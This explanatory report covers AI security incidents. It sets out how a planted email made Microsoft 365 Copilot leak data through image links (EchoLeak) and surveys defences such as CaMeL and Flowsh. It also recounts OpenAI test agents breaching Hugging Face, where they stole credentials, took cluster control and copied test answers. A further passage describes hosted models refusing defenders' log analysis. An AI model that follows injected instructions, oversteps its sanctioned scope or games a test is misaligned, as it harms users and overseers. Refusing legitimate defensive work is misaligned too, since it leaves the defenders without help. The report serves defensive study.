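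In that case, the canaries showed that an outsider had obtained prompts sent to Together, but they could not show how. An investigator who had only the triggered secrets might have looked for an intruder on the inference servers, when the leak was in a test collection. The cause was an ordinary mistake, a credential in public code, like the master key that LiteLLM had published in May. This time an AI agent made the mistake, and the stolen text was in a store that customers probably did not know existed.

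Dragos's central claim, that outsiders read prompts at providers without the providers noticing, is convincing. Dragos sells security services, so it has an interest in the subject, and readers cannot check its account with the providers it does not name. But OpenRouter acted on the findings, and both MiniMax and Together confirmed that text from customers' requests had gone where it should not have.

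### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model, so the 125 endpoints may belong to fewer than 125 companies. The researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, and OpenRouter included other endpoints as a precaution. It notified every customer who might have been affected and said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

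By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named its three breached providers either, and neither company has said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter's announcement links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together. The links show only that these companies published notices, and some affected providers have published nothing.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to other companies, and it will require some form of validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. Previously, it seems to have relied largely on providers' own claims when it put them on the ZDR list. Regular testing should help, although a provider that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to learn to recognise the test prompts.

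### Keeping keys out of reach

Customers can reduce the number of companies that see their prompts. Dragos advises them to choose which providers a router uses, avoid reseller marketplaces, and check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. OpenRouter's users can restrict requests to zero-data-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training is not enough, because a provider may still keep prompts it doesn't train on.

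Customers who deal directly with the company that runs the model avoid the router but still depend on that company's suppliers, as Notion's customers discovered. Running a model on one's own machine avoids all of these companies. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should consider it only for their most sensitive work. The owner also has to secure the server, which many owners of open Ollama servers have failed to do.

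Keeping secrets out of prompts is simpler. Hong Kong's government told its staff in July 2026 not to enter classified or personal data into public AI services, and Taiwan's cabinet has a similar rule for confidential information. A company can give its employees the same instruction, but coding agents may still send configuration files that contain passwords. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used some of these models to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed and revoke it.

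Short-lived keys make such leaks less serious, because a stolen permanent key works until someone notices the theft. An application can instead prove its identity to the cloud company and receive a credential that expires after, say, an hour, then request a new one when needed. The thieves in Dragos's largest case tested some keys within hours, by which time a one-hour key would often have expired.

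An expiry time does not help against a thief who acts quickly and has enough permissions. The attackers who tried to create new users and new model keys were trying to keep their access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. A short-lived credential must therefore also be unable to create others. An intruder who controls the application's own machine can request a new credential every hour, as the application does.

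Some suppliers still need a stored key. A testing service like Braintrust, for example, needs one to call models on its customers' behalf. A company can give each supplier a different key, with its own spending limit and access only to the models that supplier needs. If someone misuses one key, the company can cancel it without interrupting the other suppliers. Because each supplier has its own key, the company also knows which one to ask about the leak, just as Dragos could trace a stolen secret to a single prompt.

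## Assistants that act on hostile text: EchoLeak and over-broad access

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that they could get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and chat history. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add text to a mailbox it searches by emailing an employee. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

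### How an email could extract private data

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account of the attack. An attacker sends an employee a long email that touches on many workplace subjects. Later, the employee asks Copilot about one of them, such as parental leave. Copilot retrieves the company's leave policy along with the email, which also seems relevant, and puts both into the prompt. Instructions in the email make the model pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requests the image to display it, which sends the information to the attacker.

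Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" flaw because the employee does not have to click on anything. The attack still depends on the employee asking Copilot a question that brings up the email, which is why the email covered so many subjects.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how Microsoft's safeguards failed at each stage. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed some ways of writing them. A content security policy, an ordinary web rule, let the browser load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from any other site on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

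Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta". The leak needed all three elements: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

| Ingredient | In EchoLeak | Without it | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The stranger's email | The model has no hostile instructions to follow | Answers that draw on mail from customers and suppliers |
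| Private data | Files, messages and earlier conversation in the prompt | The answer can leak only what the attacker already knows | Most of Copilot's purpose |
| Outward channel | The browser's request for an image | The data stays on the employee's screen | Outside images in answers |

In Copilot's case, the outward channel was the easiest part of the attack to remove. Removing it would have stopped the leak, but the email could still have changed Copilot's answer, for example by making it give the employee a false account number for a supplier.

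A channel for sending data out is harder to remove when the assistant needs it for its work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email could make it send inbox data to an attacker's site. The request came from the service's machines, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

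*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses another example, involving coding agents connected to GitHub. A stranger posts a problem report in a public project, and a developer asks an agent to deal with it. Text in the report then leads the agent to copy material from private repositories into a public code proposal. The material leaves through the same tool that the developer wants the agent to use.

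### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its findings. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside mail out of some answers.

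Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had confirmed that "no customers were affected". The cautious version is safer, although Microsoft, which runs the service, could search its records much more thoroughly than an outsider could. In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in real use, not that there were real victims. Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. According to Ravia, EchoLeak differed because it needed no particular action by the user and could take any data in the prompt.

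Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both listed it as requiring no attacker privileges on the victim's systems.

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) set out its general approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It assumes that some injections will get past its classifiers and tries to prevent those from doing harm. It blocks known leak routes with fixed rules, and when someone reports a new route, it also looks for variants. It asks for the user's consent before some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

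Fixed rules are more reliable than a classifier, but someone has to find each route before a rule can block it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft classed it as command injection and had already fixed it on its servers.

### Is prompt injection an old flaw?

According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classified EchoLeak as "injection", a general category that also includes SQL injection, the old database attack mentioned earlier.

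SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose the appliance company's staff can look up customers by surname. The program puts whatever they type between two quotation marks and sends the database a command such as: find the customers whose surname is 'Smith'. This works until somebody types O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it ends the surname after the O and processes the rest as part of the command. "Brien" isn't valid SQL there, so the search fails. An attacker would type something that is valid, and the database would run it.

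Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so nothing in the surname can change that structure. This works for any text, so the program does not have to recognise hostile text.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that no equivalent fix exists for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, points out that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark part of a prompt as data, but the model processes the mark as more text. For example, Microsoft's Spotlighting method can insert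 a special character between the words of an outside document and tell the model not to obey text marked this way. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He warns developers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases, and safer methods became standard only after about a decade of breaches. He fears that companies will build language models into most of their applications just as carelessly.

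Models have become much better at ignoring hostile text since EchoLeak. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test attacks on each of five models with no added defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, but 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

However, a model that resists every known attack it is tested on may still fail against new ones. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, and none succeeded. They then had a model rewrite each attack so that it concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a certain condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded.

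Chang and colleagues also raise a difficulty that better training may not remove. In one of their examples, a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to a given address. The assistant should treat this instruction as part of the text if the user asked for a summary, but follow it if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. No filter can therefore classify the instruction correctly without taking the user's request into account. This problem doesn't arise with a surname typed into a search box, which is never supposed to be a command.

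A model can also be too cautious with suspicious text. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, tested tasks such as translation and editing, in which the model should process every sentence, including those that look like commands. A model that leaves a suspicious sentence out of a translation resists the attack but translates badly, and most security tests do not distinguish this from resisting the attack while translating the full text. Among the 48 combinations of models and defences in the study, the most secure resisted 99.3% of attacks but handled the text faithfully only 71.0% to 73.9% of the time. The most faithful model scored 96.5% for fidelity and 47.8% for security.

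Prompt injection is therefore an old mistake, but the old remedy cannot be applied inside the model. David C suggests comparing it to another old problem, the confused deputy.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a printing program on a shared computer is allowed to read every file so that it can print any of them. A user who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the program to print it. If the program checks only its own permissions and not the user's, it prints the file.

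Programmers can fix the printing program by having it check the user's permissions instead of its own. In EchoLeak, the deputy was Copilot, which could read company files with the employee's permissions, while the email's sender had no right to read them. The same fix would not work for Copilot because the model had combined text from the employee, the company and a stranger into one answer, with no record of whose words had led to which part. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

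For this reason, he recommends limiting the damage a confused model can do. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

This is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the access its work requires. In the running example, the support assistant has to look up orders. If the model could choose which customer's orders to request, a hostile passage in a supplier's manual could make it fetch another customer's. The application should take the customer's identity from the login and have the database refuse requests for anyone else's orders. Even if the model then requested another customer's address, the database would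 not return it. For refunds, the application could set a low limit and send anything larger to a member of staff.

These limits work even if nobody detects the injection, but they do not make the answers trustworthy. The same manual could still make the assistant give dangerous repair advice.

### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Some tasks, such as reading a customer's email and updating an order, require an assistant to read untrusted text and have the authority to act. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of model can guarantee this, so they design more restricted agents.

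One way to provide the guarantee is information-flow control, in which the software around the model attaches labels to every piece of data. Microsoft's FIDES system, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, uses one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything the assistant produces from several sources is trusted only if all the sources are. The secrecy label can list who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, a summary of both is only for the people on both lists:

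{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Before each action, the software compares the labels with a fixed policy. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could not then send company data to an outside address, whatever the model decided. This would have stopped EchoLeak only if the designers had treated displaying an image as a way of sending data. In 2025, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with its policy checks on. With the checks off, its extra machinery alone reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

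CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program listing the steps. If the user wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague, the program might fetch the notes, have a quarantined model summarise them, and send the result. The quarantined model reads the notes but cannot use tools, so hostile text in them cannot add a step such as sending a copy to a stranger. The text can at most affect which planned steps the program takes and what the summary contains.

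Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in this design when several agents work together. One agent may put text from a database into its request to another, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. In their demonstration, a hostile database entry made the agents send applicants' details to an outside address, even though CaMeL protected each agent. They closed the gap with multi-CaMeL, which separates each request into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model never sees the data, and the software refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool.

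This is very close to a parameterised query. The instruction has a gap, and the program fills it after the plan is fixed. David C is right that the model itself does not separate instructions from data, but developers can build that separation around it. He recommends safeguards of this kind and cites the original CaMeL work.

### What the restrictions cost

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, used to measure usefulness, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share for those two models by less than one further point.

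Much of this loss occurs because the planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format. A task also fails if the right next step depends on something unforeseen in a document. Stronger models write better plans, which probably explains why they lost less.

The average overstates what a company with a current model would gain, because nearly all the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack in this benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made the model less useful without preventing any attacks. The case for accepting that loss depends on attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model they tried.

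The 40 rewritten attacks by Chang and colleagues provide a small test of this kind.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 40 | User tasks completed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 | 11 |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes injected text | 3 | 36 |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 3 | 16 |

With so few cases, the difference between one successful attack and three could easily be chance, but the difference between 11 completed tasks and 36 is too large to be chance. On these numbers, PromptArmor would be the better choice for most assistants that do nothing very dangerous. CaMeL's guarantee matters more where one successful attack could empty a bank account, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection until a filter misses it, but no rewording lets the injection change CaMeL's plan.

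However, the guarantee covers only the plan. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, hostile text in the invoice might make the quarantined model report a total of $50 instead of $500. The assistant would then give a wrong answer even though it followed its plan. Chang and colleagues point out that saving notes for later conversations creates another gap. The assistant may later treat a hostile instruction in its memory as trusted text, because the software no longer records where it came from.

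The newest of these designs, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), applies information-flow control to the shell, the program through which coding agents run commands on a computer. Because a command's effects are hard to predict, Flowsh runs it in isolation, tracks which files and websites it reads, and labels the results accordingly. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against the policy, and it checks network requests before they leave because data can't be recalled once sent. Files keep their labels between sessions, so a file from an untrusted website is still treated as untrusted a week later.

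If an action breaks the policy, Flowsh asks the user. Many coding agents already ask for approval, but so often that people stop reading the requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code users approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself, but it makes it easy to approve the rare harmful one without noticing.

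Compared with a loosely restricted shell that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The share of completed tasks fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. In a separate test with no approvals, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

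Nineteen attacks is a small sample, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which also makes coding agents. But because of that assumption, the result does not depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion, and better models will not make it out of date. Flowsh does assume that nobody has tampered with the model, so its guarantees do not cover a backdoored one. It also relies on correct labels. If a company marks all internal email as trusted, a dishonest employee or an intruder using an employee's account can write instructions that Flowsh will accept.

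### Vercel: broad access without a fooled model

In April 2026 an attacker got in through an AI tool to the internal systems of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, without needing to fool a model.

The tool came from Context.ai, which builds AI agents for businesses. In June 2025 it released an "AI Office Suite" for individual users. The suite's agents could work on presentations, documents and spreadsheets and take actions in the user's other applications. Users granted this access through OAuth, a system in which one service gives another a token instead of the user's password. The token specifies what its holder may do. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All".

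In March 2026 an intruder broke into the cloud account behind the office suite. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's account on Google Workspace, a service for company email and documents, and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications often keep database passwords and API keys, including keys for language models. The attacker obtained variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading a variable back.

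Vercel said the breach affected a limited number of customers and told them to replace their credentials. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with its published software packages. This was important because Vercel maintains Next.js, which developers download about six million times a week. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reports that the security company Hudson Rock suggested password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. The employee had apparently been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock based this on the computer's browser history and logs.

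Vercel traces the incident to the breach of Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's Google settings let an employee grant such broad access. The two accounts are compatible, and the incident required both the breach and the permissive settings.

EchoLeak and the Vercel breach both used an assistant's access against the person who had granted it, but they call for different defences. In EchoLeak, the attacker never held the employee's permissions and had to get Copilot to use them. At Vercel, the attacker had the token and could use it directly without prompting any agent, so CaMeL, Flowsh or a perfect prompt-injection filter would have made no difference.

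Least privilege would have helped in both cases. A token limited to the documents the employee wanted edited would have been far less useful to the attacker. Employees have little reason to choose such a token, because an agent that can reach everything is more convenient and "Allow All" takes one click. The company's administrators are better placed to set the limit. Google Workspace lets them decide which outside applications employees may connect and what data those applications may reach, so an employee has to ask before trying a new AI tool.

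## A breach through several layers: Hugging Face, July 2026

Over-broad credentials also helped an intruder use a malicious dataset to breach several clusters at Hugging Face, the model hub. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the dataset ran code on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded datasets. The intruder then gained control of the host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

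OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a set of AI agents running OpenAI's models, which the company had been testing for their ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfigured connection had let its models reach real systems during security tests.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The table lists the stages in order.

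| Stage | Tier | Ordinary weakness | Safeguard that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of other people's accounts | Application | Users' credentials left in public | Cancelling exposed credentials |
| Opening the dataset | Application, through a file from the model tier | Software that obeys a stranger's file | A disposable worker that holds no secrets |
| Control of the host | Infrastructure | Weak isolation of the worker | A separate virtual machine for each job |
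| Collecting credentials | Infrastructure | Many keys in one place | Separate, short-lived keys |
| Moving into other clusters | Infrastructure | One administrator credential for many clusters | A limited credential for each cluster |

### Datasets that run code

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Visitors can browse and search many datasets on the website without downloading them, so the company's own machines have to open the files. The appliance company in the running example can refuse a stranger's dataset, but accepting them is part of Hugging Face's business. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Martin Alderson as saying that the company has "more interfaces than I can count which run untrusted models and code". A firewall is little help because harmful files arrive by the same route as harmless ones.

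Datasets come in many formats, so they often include a configuration file that specifies which files the loading software should open and how to interpret them. Some include their own loading program. These features save researchers work, but, like pickle files for models, they also give the author some control over the machine that opens the dataset.

The agents started with other people's accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, all with write access. The Reuters report *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA, 2026) says that in May OpenAI's agents had already hijacked user accounts and looked for flaws in the site. Cancelling the exposed credentials would probably only have slowed the agents down, since anyone can open a new account.

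The agents then used two flaws in the loading software. The first let a dataset make the worker return the contents of its own files, including passwords and tokens from its settings. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

The second flaw was a template injection. A template is text with gaps that software fills in, and many template languages can also do calculations or call functions. If software processes a template written by a stranger, the stranger may be able to run code. As with SQL injection, the program treats data as a command. Programmers can fix this problem, for example by accepting only settings from a fixed list.

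In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both flaws as ways to run code. The later account is more useful to defenders because it shows that the agents could take credentials from the worker without running a program on it. A monitor that looked only for unexpected programs would have missed that theft.

OpenAI calls both flaws zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before the software's owner knew about them. Hugging Face therefore had no patch to install. It has since closed both routes, but a service that opens so many kinds of file probably has other undiscovered flaws.

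A safer design assumes that a dataset will sometimes take over the worker. Hugging Face could open each dataset in a small virtual machine, allow the machine only the network connection it needs to fetch the file and return the result, and delete the machine afterwards. The worker would still need a credential, but this could be a token that covers only that dataset and expires within minutes. Agents who took over such a worker would find very little to steal.

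Starting a virtual machine for every upload takes time and computing power. One compromise would be to use virtual machines only for complicated formats and process plain tables in the usual way. Another would be to store the complicated files without previewing them, so that only users who chose to download them would run the risk.

### From one worker to several clusters

The worker ran in a container, and Hugging Face did not explain in its first disclosure how the agents went from the container to controlling the host. But the company responded with stricter admission controls, the rules a cluster uses to decide which containers may start. Such rules can block containers configured to access their host, so the workers may well have had more privileges than they needed.

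Control of a host also gives access to the credentials on it. The agents collected cloud credentials, which let a machine use storage and other services, and cluster credentials, which let it communicate with the cluster's control software. According to AuthMind, a vendor that analysed the timeline, one stored secret held 136 keys. Hugging Face attributes everything that followed to the agents reading this secret.

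One of the keys let new devices join the company's private network. It was meant for automated jobs, which may have to connect without a person present. The agents used it to enrol devices 181 times and gained access to 22 machines, some of which were connected to the company's source code. A single-use key would have stopped most of these enrolments, but engineers would then have needed a way to issue a new key for each job.

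Another credential gave the agents control of clusters. Kubernetes accepts commands from anyone with a valid credential, and a full administrator can start programs on any machine in the cluster and read the secrets stored there. Hugging Face's internal connector, a program that links services to clusters, used the same administrator credential on nearly every cluster it served. The agents impersonated the connector and became administrators of two clusters within a second.

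The ShadowRay intruders spread through a scheduler that accepted jobs from anyone. Hugging Face's clusters required a credential, but the agents had a valid one. A firewall between the clusters would have offered limited protection because it would have needed to let the connector through. If each cluster had required a different credential with narrower rights, the agents would have had to steal the credentials one at a time.

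Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the agents' progress into twelve steps. In ten steps the agents read something they could use, and in the other two they used something they had already read to create tokens. Delinea sells products for managing credentials, so it benefits from this interpretation. But OpenAI's account supports it, listing credentials for clusters, databases, messaging, source code and cloud services stolen from workers in four regions.

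Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read the secret that contained 136 keys.

Restricting outgoing connections would have helped less here than against the ShadowRay intruders, who had to contact outside sites. According to the summary in Schneier on Security, the agents sent the output of their commands back through Hugging Face's own programming interface and through datasets they controlled. A machine that processes datasets may need that interface, so a list of approved sites would probably include it.

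### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test the agents were taking or to a related one, and the company believes the agents were looking for the answers. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches.

Dubach warns that the figure of five covers only customers' content. The agents also accessed an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and a small number of source-code repositories. OpenAI adds that they ran code on dozens of servers, gained root access to one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Their control may have extended beyond that one server, because OpenAI's timeline also lists "administrator-equivalent or host-level access" across multiple clusters, and a cluster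 administrator can often take over individual machines.

OpenAI and Hugging Face gave different accounts of which database the agents reached. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that, according to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, the agents reached a separate database belonging to the dataset service but never the hub's main database. The main database accepted connections only over private links and from approved addresses, and this simple network rule protected it even after the agents had stolen many credentials.

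Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Tampering with any of these could have turned the breach into a supply chain attack on the site's users.

However, the agents had gained write access to some systems. Dubach therefore points out that they may have been able to alter the software Hugging Face released, although the company found no unauthorised change in it. The company also found no bulk copying from the database and no changes to it, but this finding covers only the machines it examined.

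According to OpenAI, agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site.

The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage as much as the safeguards did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive request, they used a mode that only simulates the action (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A criminal with the same permissions might have deleted data or put a backdoor in a popular model.

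### Who was responsible for the open endpoint?

The agents launched the attack from a container at the cloud company Modal. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that a customer had put an application on the internet without a login. The application was designed to compile and run code from anyone who sent it. The agents' code ran inside the customer's container, Modal's isolation held, and no other customer's work was affected. Modal says it never makes such access public by default.

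Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the application was associated with CyberGym, a security test from the same research group as the test OpenAI was running. Jingxuan He, a member of that group, did not know who had set up the application but said they had done so insecurely. Dubach adds that the original version of CyberGym does not have the exposed endpoint, so the fault lay with whoever had deployed this copy.

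Under the shared responsibility described earlier, Modal kept its customers apart as required, but the customer failed to control access to the application. According to Forlini, Hugging Face also corrected its report to say that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure.

Modal's isolation was meant to protect its own systems and other customers, but the victim was another company on the internet. The agents needed only a machine that would run their code and let them contact other sites, so they could use the container even though its isolation worked. Modal recommends a login, a list of approved addresses and limits on outgoing traffic for anything open to the public. It could reasonably limit outgoing traffic automatically when a customer lets strangers run code without a login, since the customer has little reason to think about victims elsewhere.

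Closing this endpoint might not have prevented the attack, because the internet has so many open servers that the agents might well have found another base. OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, using one account as a relay and another to store data.

OpenAI had more opportunity than Modal or its customer to prevent the intrusion. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June. Staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the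 FBI.

Schneier on Security asks why the United States is not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent, because no OpenAI employee is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. That difficulty does not excuse the decision to continue after the June alert.

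Hugging Face remains responsible for the flaws in its loader and for its shared administrator credential. It could not control OpenAI's test or the application at Modal, but a criminal could have exploited the same weaknesses without them.

### Detection by AI, and safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate signs of an attack from routine noise in its security signals. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The agents had been in the company's systems for about two and a half days when it cut them off. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

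The agents were not hard to notice. Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, including those outside Hugging Face, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most failed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar methods with new speed and autonomy. The SANS Institute points out that nobody had told the agents to be stealthy. Criminals could give their agents that instruction, which might make detection much harder next time.

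Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. The list of credentials was particularly urgent because the company had to cancel them.

The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and harmful code. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. A safeguard that checks only the request cannot reliably distinguish an investigator asking what a harmful program does from a criminal trying to improve it, because both may submit the same program.

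Hugging Face therefore switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to decipher most of the agents' encrypted code. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack logs, and the credentials they contained, inside the company. This was a sensible precaution, because Dragos's tests later that year showed that inference providers can lose secrets in prompts without noticing.

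Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

In the same disclosure, Hugging Face complained that safeguards had blocked its own work while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. It did not yet know which models the attack had used, and suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. They were OpenAI models, whose refusals OpenAI had deliberately reduced for the test. The incident therefore does not show that criminals could already get such capable models without safeguards, although OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

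OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and helping Hugging Face's staff use OpenAI's models for defence. In such a programme, the provider decides beforehand which organisations to trust, so it does not have to rely on the request alone. The programme is most useful to defenders who join before an attack, and they still have to send their logs to another company. OpenAI's offer also does not show how Anthropic's models would respond to the same request.

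Investigators can work without AI, but more slowly. According to the SANS Institute, they have used the underlying techniques for twenty years, and AI has cut the time needed to reconstruct events across several systems from three or four days to about one. Without AI, the reconstruction would have taken longer than the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

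## Ordinary security controls applied to AI: the NIST overlays

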